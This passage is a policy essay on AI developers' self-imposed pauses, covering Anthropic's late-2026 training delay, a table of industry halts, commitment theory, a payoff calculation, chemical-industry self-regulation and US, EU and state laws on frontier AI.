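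IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* also reports three smaller restraints. Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models because they had not met the standards it thought necessary, and it limited the internal use of one model while testing continued. It would also try a 14-day wait before letting a newly trained model that advanced its capabilities help build more powerful successors. Amodei wanted the law to require a much longer wait. The postponed releases may be closer to a pause trigger than the training delay is, since the models had failed to meet some standard. But if Anthropic had written that standard down in advance, the announcement did not disclose it.

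Anthropic's policy almost certainly did not require the training delay. Neither duty to delay seems to have applied, for the reasons above, and Amodei called the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral", which would be an odd way to describe steps its policy required. In April, Anthropic had added a statement that it "would strongly consider" pausing in situations the duties did not cover, and the delay fits that statement well.

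The threshold may still have had some influence. Anthropic announced the delay twenty days after declaring the threshold met, and its plans for that point included better security and alignment. The delay also resembles what the abandoned rule would have produced. Version 2.2 of the policy barred Anthropic from training a more capable model until it met the security standard its existing model required. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training a more capable model because it wanted better security, though it had decided for itself that its security was not yet good enough.

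At the end of November, it was unclear whether the delay would bind Anthropic. The company says it would otherwise have started training in November, which is plausible, but no outsider has confirmed the original date, and large training runs also slip for ordinary reasons such as late delivery of computers. The embedded evaluators Anthropic had begun to admit would be well placed to check. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if its progress on safety and security by January fell short of what it wanted, but he gave no test or number for judging that progress. If Anthropic starts in January after meeting a goal it can describe, or waits longer because it missed one, the delay will be among the better examples of restraint by an AI developer. If it starts on schedule and says only that it is satisfied, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the condition affected its decision.

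Delaying one pre-training run also does not stop Anthropic's staff from using models that have already been trained. The three unreleased models in METR's study had finished training between July and October, and METR found that Anthropic's use of such models was the main reason for its faster progress. The company had also already released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the announcement.

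The table lists every case. In the last column, "none known" means that no outside body is known to have checked the finding or the halt.

| Case | Was a condition written in advance, and met? | What stopped | For how long | Who decided | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Threshold treated as met; safeguards ready, so no duty to stop | Nothing | – | Anthropic | None known |
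| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High cyber level, applied as a precaution | Nothing | – | OpenAI | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Critical cyber level, not ruled out; confirmed in September | Internal work that fell short of new controls | Under four weeks | OpenAI | None known |
| OpenAI reinforcement learning, August 2026 | No; followed incidents | Training that prepares the latest models for release; largest planned run | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | OpenAI | None known |
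| Anthropic evaluations and environments, August 2026 | No; followed incidents | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Anthropic | None known |
| Meta's Muse launch, by September 2026 | None known | A release | Not stated | Meta | None known |
| OpenAI training, September 2026 | No; followed incidents | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | About six days, to 1 October | OpenAI | None known |
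| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None known; failed internal tests | Public release | Shelved; GPT-6.2 followed after about seven weeks | OpenAI | None known |
| Anthropic's research threshold, November 2026 | Yes, on the company's forecast | Nothing | – | Anthropic | METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed by July |
| Anthropic releases and internal use, November 2026 | Standards not met; not published in advance | General release of some models; some internal use of one | Not stated | Anthropic | None known |
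| Anthropic pre-training, November 2026 | No; a precaution | Pre-training of the next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Anthropic | None known |

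## What makes a self-written halt hard to escape?

According to Oliver Habryka, Anthropic employees used to say that the scaling policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he tells his crew to tie him up, plug their own ears with wax and ignore him if he asks to be released. The rope alone would not have saved him, because an obedient crew would have untied him when he asked. Anthropic's board kept the power to change the policy, and in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

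### Promises that somebody else holds

The philosopher Jon Elster built a theory of self-control on the story of Ulysses in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). By his definition, people bind themselves when they do something now to make themselves more likely to carry out a particular decision later. The act must set off some process in the outside world, so a private resolution doesn't count, and it must be easier than the later decision would be without it. A published scaling policy meets the second requirement because the company signs it before it has a model to give up. It meets the first only weakly, because journalists, employees and rivals will notice if the company breaks its word but can't force it to stop.

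The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why someone might want to give others power over them. A company benefits from being open to lawsuits, for example, because few people would do business with a company they could not sue. In later work on self-command, he described a Denver clinic for cocaine addicts. A doctor in treatment could write a letter to the state medical board confessing to drug use and leave it with the clinic, which would mail it after a relapse. The threat worked because the clinic held the letter. Schelling also observed that the law does not enforce promises people make to themselves, since the person who receives a promise can waive it.

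Much of what AI developers have promised is close to a promise to themselves. When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei pledged to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* Eleven days later, Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. Both pledges depend on a belief held by the person making them.

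The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest thing Anthropic has to an outside body that can hold it to its own halt. The trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats. But the founders can dissolve the trust if all seven founders agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over delaying a model. The trust still offers some protection, because dissolving it would be much harder and more conspicuous than amending a policy.

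According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical personal blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, stated that the company had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model for more than a month. The blogger complains that outsiders cannot check the dates, but believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the account of the delay more credible, but it gives nobody a right to insist that Anthropic keep waiting until its security improves.

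### The case for keeping a way out

A halt that cannot be loosened is dangerous if something unforeseen happens and only the developer knows how to respond. Developers write their conditions years before the models exist, using tests that may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a sixfold safety buffer that the company later decided the science could not support. If a regulator had made that number permanent, Anthropic might have paused for no good reason, or complied with the rule while a danger it had not foreseen went untested. The exemptions from the 2014 pause on virus research met a similar need for flexibility.

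Making a rule impossible to amend can also weaken it from the start, because the company then has reason to write its conditions vaguely, set them high or publish none.

These are good reasons to allow amendments, but not to let the developer approve them alone. A developer may change its rule because it has learned that the rule was wrong or because the rule has become expensive to follow, and it will give outsiders the first reason either way. Its staff may not be sure which reason moved them. To separate the two, a developer could ask an outside body to approve any loosening, or apply a looser rule only to models whose training has not begun. Either would still let it correct a mistake, while making it harder to rewrite a condition that a finished model has just met.

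### An illustrative calculation

Whether a developer does better by halting can depend on what its rivals do. In a made-up example, suppose its model has met the condition for pausing and the safeguards are not ready. If the developer continues, it expects harm that it values at 4. If it halts and its rivals continue, it loses customers, staff and influence worth 10. If the rivals halt too, it loses only 1.

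Suppose a developer that halts loses 1 if its rivals also halt and 10 if they don't, while continuing loses it 4 either way. If p is the probability that the rivals halt, the expected loss from halting is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 10, or 10 − 9p. Halting is better when this is less than 4, so p must exceed 2/3. A penalty of 3 for breaking its own rule raises the loss from continuing to 7, and halting is then better once p exceeds 1/3. A developer that thinks its rivals are as likely as not to halt would therefore continue without the penalty and halt with it. If the penalty exceeded 6, it would halt whatever it expected of them.

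The company's rivals face the same payoffs. If all the developers expect each other to halt, they all halt and lose 1 each. If they expect each other to continue, they all continue and lose 4 each, and none can do better by halting alone. A penalty that applies to all of them, and that all of them know about, makes each more willing to halt and gives each a reason to expect the same of the others. A competitor clause protects the company that writes it from the loss of 10, which is sensible for that company, but it gives rivals who read it less reason to expect a halt.

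In the calculation, a developer that continues loses 4 even when everyone else has stopped. In practice, a developer that carried on alone might take its rivals' customers. If that gain cancelled the harm, continuing would lose it 0 when rivals halted and 4 when they did not, an expected loss of 4 − 4p. Halting would then be better only if p exceeded 6/5, which is impossible, so no amount of trust would produce a halt. With the penalty of 3, the developer would halt if p exceeded 3/5. Whether reassurance about each other is enough, or developers also need a penalty, depends on how much the last one running would gain.

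### Responsible Care

Chemical companies have tried self-regulation without penalties. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the industry came to fear strict new laws. From 1989 the main American trade association required its members to join its Responsible Care programme. Members accepted a set of principles and six codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. At first they assessed their own progress. The association could in principle expel a member that fell short, but it is not known to have done so in the programme's early years.

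Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used American factories' mandatory annual reports of toxic chemical releases from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated the normal releases for a plant of a given size and line of business, then compared how far members and non-members departed from that estimate. Companies that were dirtier than others in their sector were more likely to join. The industry as a whole improved faster after the programme began, but King and Lenox found no evidence that membership sped up improvement. By their estimates, members improved more slowly than non-members.

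The study has limits. Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. The factories reported their own releases. Some non-members may have cleaned up because the programme raised expectations for everyone, in which case comparing members with them would understate the programme's effect.

Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, published in 2013, took more account of who chose to join and reached a similar result on pollution. Members' plants released about 16 per cent more, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. In a companion study, however, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that the programme had cut accidents by more than two-thirds. This is probably because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas routine pollution mostly harms its neighbours. AI developers may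 similarly be reliable about protecting model weights, which are valuable to them, and less reliable about pausing, which mostly benefits other people. Responsible Care never asked a member to close a plant, though, so it is only indirect evidence about halts.

### Pausing together

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the research organisation GovAI, describes how developers might halt as a group. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already released, and does not publish related research. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same. Work resumes only after researchers have analysed the dangerous capability and put precautions in place, and the models meet set safety thresholds.

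The paper does not set those thresholds or define "similar", although how many companies must stop depends on that definition. Alaga and Schuett thought the trigger should be rare because the remedy is so intrusive, but that it must not miss a dangerous model. They left open how to balance the two. They did advise developers to plan other uses for idle computers and avoid promising release dates. A pause will be more expensive for a company that has done neither.

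They proposed four versions, which differ in who holds the promise:

- Developers pause voluntarily, and only public pressure holds them to it.
- Developers agree with each other to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests the models of several developers, who agree to pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

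An agreement between developers could create contractual liability for breaking it, which is roughly the penalty in the calculation above. But Alaga and Schuett identify antitrust law as an obstacle. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact between competitors to withhold their products resembles a cartel. Concern for safety is not a dependable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a national society of engineers that had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the Court held that competitors could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. A brief pause tied to a failed test is narrower than a ban on price bidding, and a court might accept it as a reasonable safety standard, but company lawyers would have to advise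 on it before any court had ruled.

A shared auditor could ease the problem, because each developer would sign its own contract and learn of a failed test from the auditor instead of a rival. A court might still infer a single agreement from the separate contracts. METR has already had staff inside Anthropic, but neither organisation has announced that METR has the right to make the company pause. Only the fourth version clearly avoids the problem, since companies that obey a statute need no agreement with each other.

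### What the law adds to a company's own rule

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes it illegal for the developers it covers to ignore a pause trigger in their own published framework, though it does not require them to include one. It covers developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

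Under SB 53, a company can still rewrite its trigger, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Tarn, the invented developer, replaced a security test by outside attackers with an internal review and began training the next morning. It would have complied by publishing the change and its reasons a few weeks later. If it had begun training without changing its framework, it would have violated the statute. A developer that wanted tighter terms could state in its framework that changes take effect only after publication, as Anthropic did in 2023, and the statute would then require it to follow that procedure too.

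A large developer can be fined at most $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. That is about 0.001 per cent of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised in its share offering. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that used $500 million of computing, the maximum fines would have been $50 million and $150 million. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more than any of these fines, because staff, customers and investors would hear of it.

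There is also some doubt about whether SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its scaling policy. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law. If that is the company's legal framework, breaching the scaling policy may not violate the duty to comply. However, SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and this ban is not limited to the framework.

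New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in March 2026, it closely follows California's law, with the same duty to comply with a published framework and the same 30 days for explaining changes. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), it also creates an oversight office that can make rules within the state's financial regulator, and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. DWT describes the penalties as applying to failures to report and inaccurate information, so it is unclear whether they would apply to a company that accurately reported ignoring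 its own trigger. Both state laws may also face a federal challenge, because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state rules that exceed a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

The European Union backs a less binding text with larger penalties. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is formally voluntary, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the European Commission intends to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it. Signatories commit to proceeding with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they set in their own frameworks. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. A signatory that ignored its own criteria would therefore have to explain itself to a regulator that can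 impose such fines. A developer can avoid the code's commitments by not signing, as Meta did, but it remains subject to the Act.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no penalty. Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the single-page document, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as corporate self-policing. Each company agreed to maintain internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to see that problems are fixed. None of these four layers sets a condition for stopping, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or test method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirement, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). A purely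 moral commitment is easier to escape than one backed by a penalty, as at Schelling's clinic.

### Letting a regulator block training

In its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asked for a government power to "block or deter" the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei's November essay went further, proposing that the government also be able to block the training and internal use of frontier models, under a defined administrative process. He also proposed barring a model with significantly greater abilities from helping to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, a period that an agency could lengthen. Finally, he wanted the government to be able to stop training or deployment when a model passed set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This last rule is a pause trigger in roughly the form METR described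 in 2023, controlled by a regulator. According to Mathur, Amodei's reason was that even if most developers kept voluntary standards, one that didn't could endanger the public.

Congress already had a bill with a similar power, the Frontier Act, introduced in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The US government can also stop a model by other means. Anthropic said that export controls had cut off access to two of its models from 12 June to 1 July, The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports. That halt did not depend on any condition in Anthropic's policy.

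Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model is, so regulators who judge models one at a time will give careless companies a "stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Their colleague Lifland also expects disputed judgements, but still wants the government to have that power because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. The AI Futures Project would prefer to cap the computing power a company may use for AI research. An inspector could check compliance without deciding whether a model was dangerous, although the cap would also slow harmless research.

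Others think the proposal is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Lifland's group estimated that even if the waiting period applied to every model improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. The postponed training run, which drew the headlines, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thought that estimate slightly too low. The model behind these figures has very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a visible halt can matter less than a less noticeable restriction on how a company uses what it has already trained.

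Anthropic's lobbying gives critics reason to doubt the proposal. In October the company circulated a draft bill under which only a federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request, could suspend a model. The News reports that the threat had to be imminent and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The draft barred every other agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, and would have overridden some state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, agreed with much of Amodei's essay but noted that this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. He suggested writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic backs it. That would be a fair test, but the company had not yet faced it by the end of the month.

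A market leader may also want rules that hold back its competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Elster came to a similar suspicion about constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he withdrew his earlier suggestion that a society binds itself by adopting one, because the people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others. Amodei's proposal would bind Anthropic too, and the waiting period would hurt whichever company had the best model most. If the law passed, the motive would matter less than whether the regulator used its power. The NRC's hesitation over Davis-Besse shows that a regulator with clear authority may still settle for a compromise.

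Karpf (2026), a persistent critic of technology executives, made the same point about penalties in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, when Amodei's first essay appeared in September. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish the banks. The November proposal partly addresses his objection by adding a power to block. Evaluators would still need to see enough to know when to use that power, and Mowshowitz reports that developers have not provided the full employee-like access they promised.

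Foreign rivals are the hardest problem for an American law. In the calculation above, a statute makes a halt more attractive by raising p, but only for the companies it covers. Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China might catch up, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei wants to lengthen the American lead, which he puts at six to twelve months, by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres. With a longer lead, American companies would lose less by halting while Chinese developers continue. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far more than any such lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. By the end of November the two governments had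 agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks.
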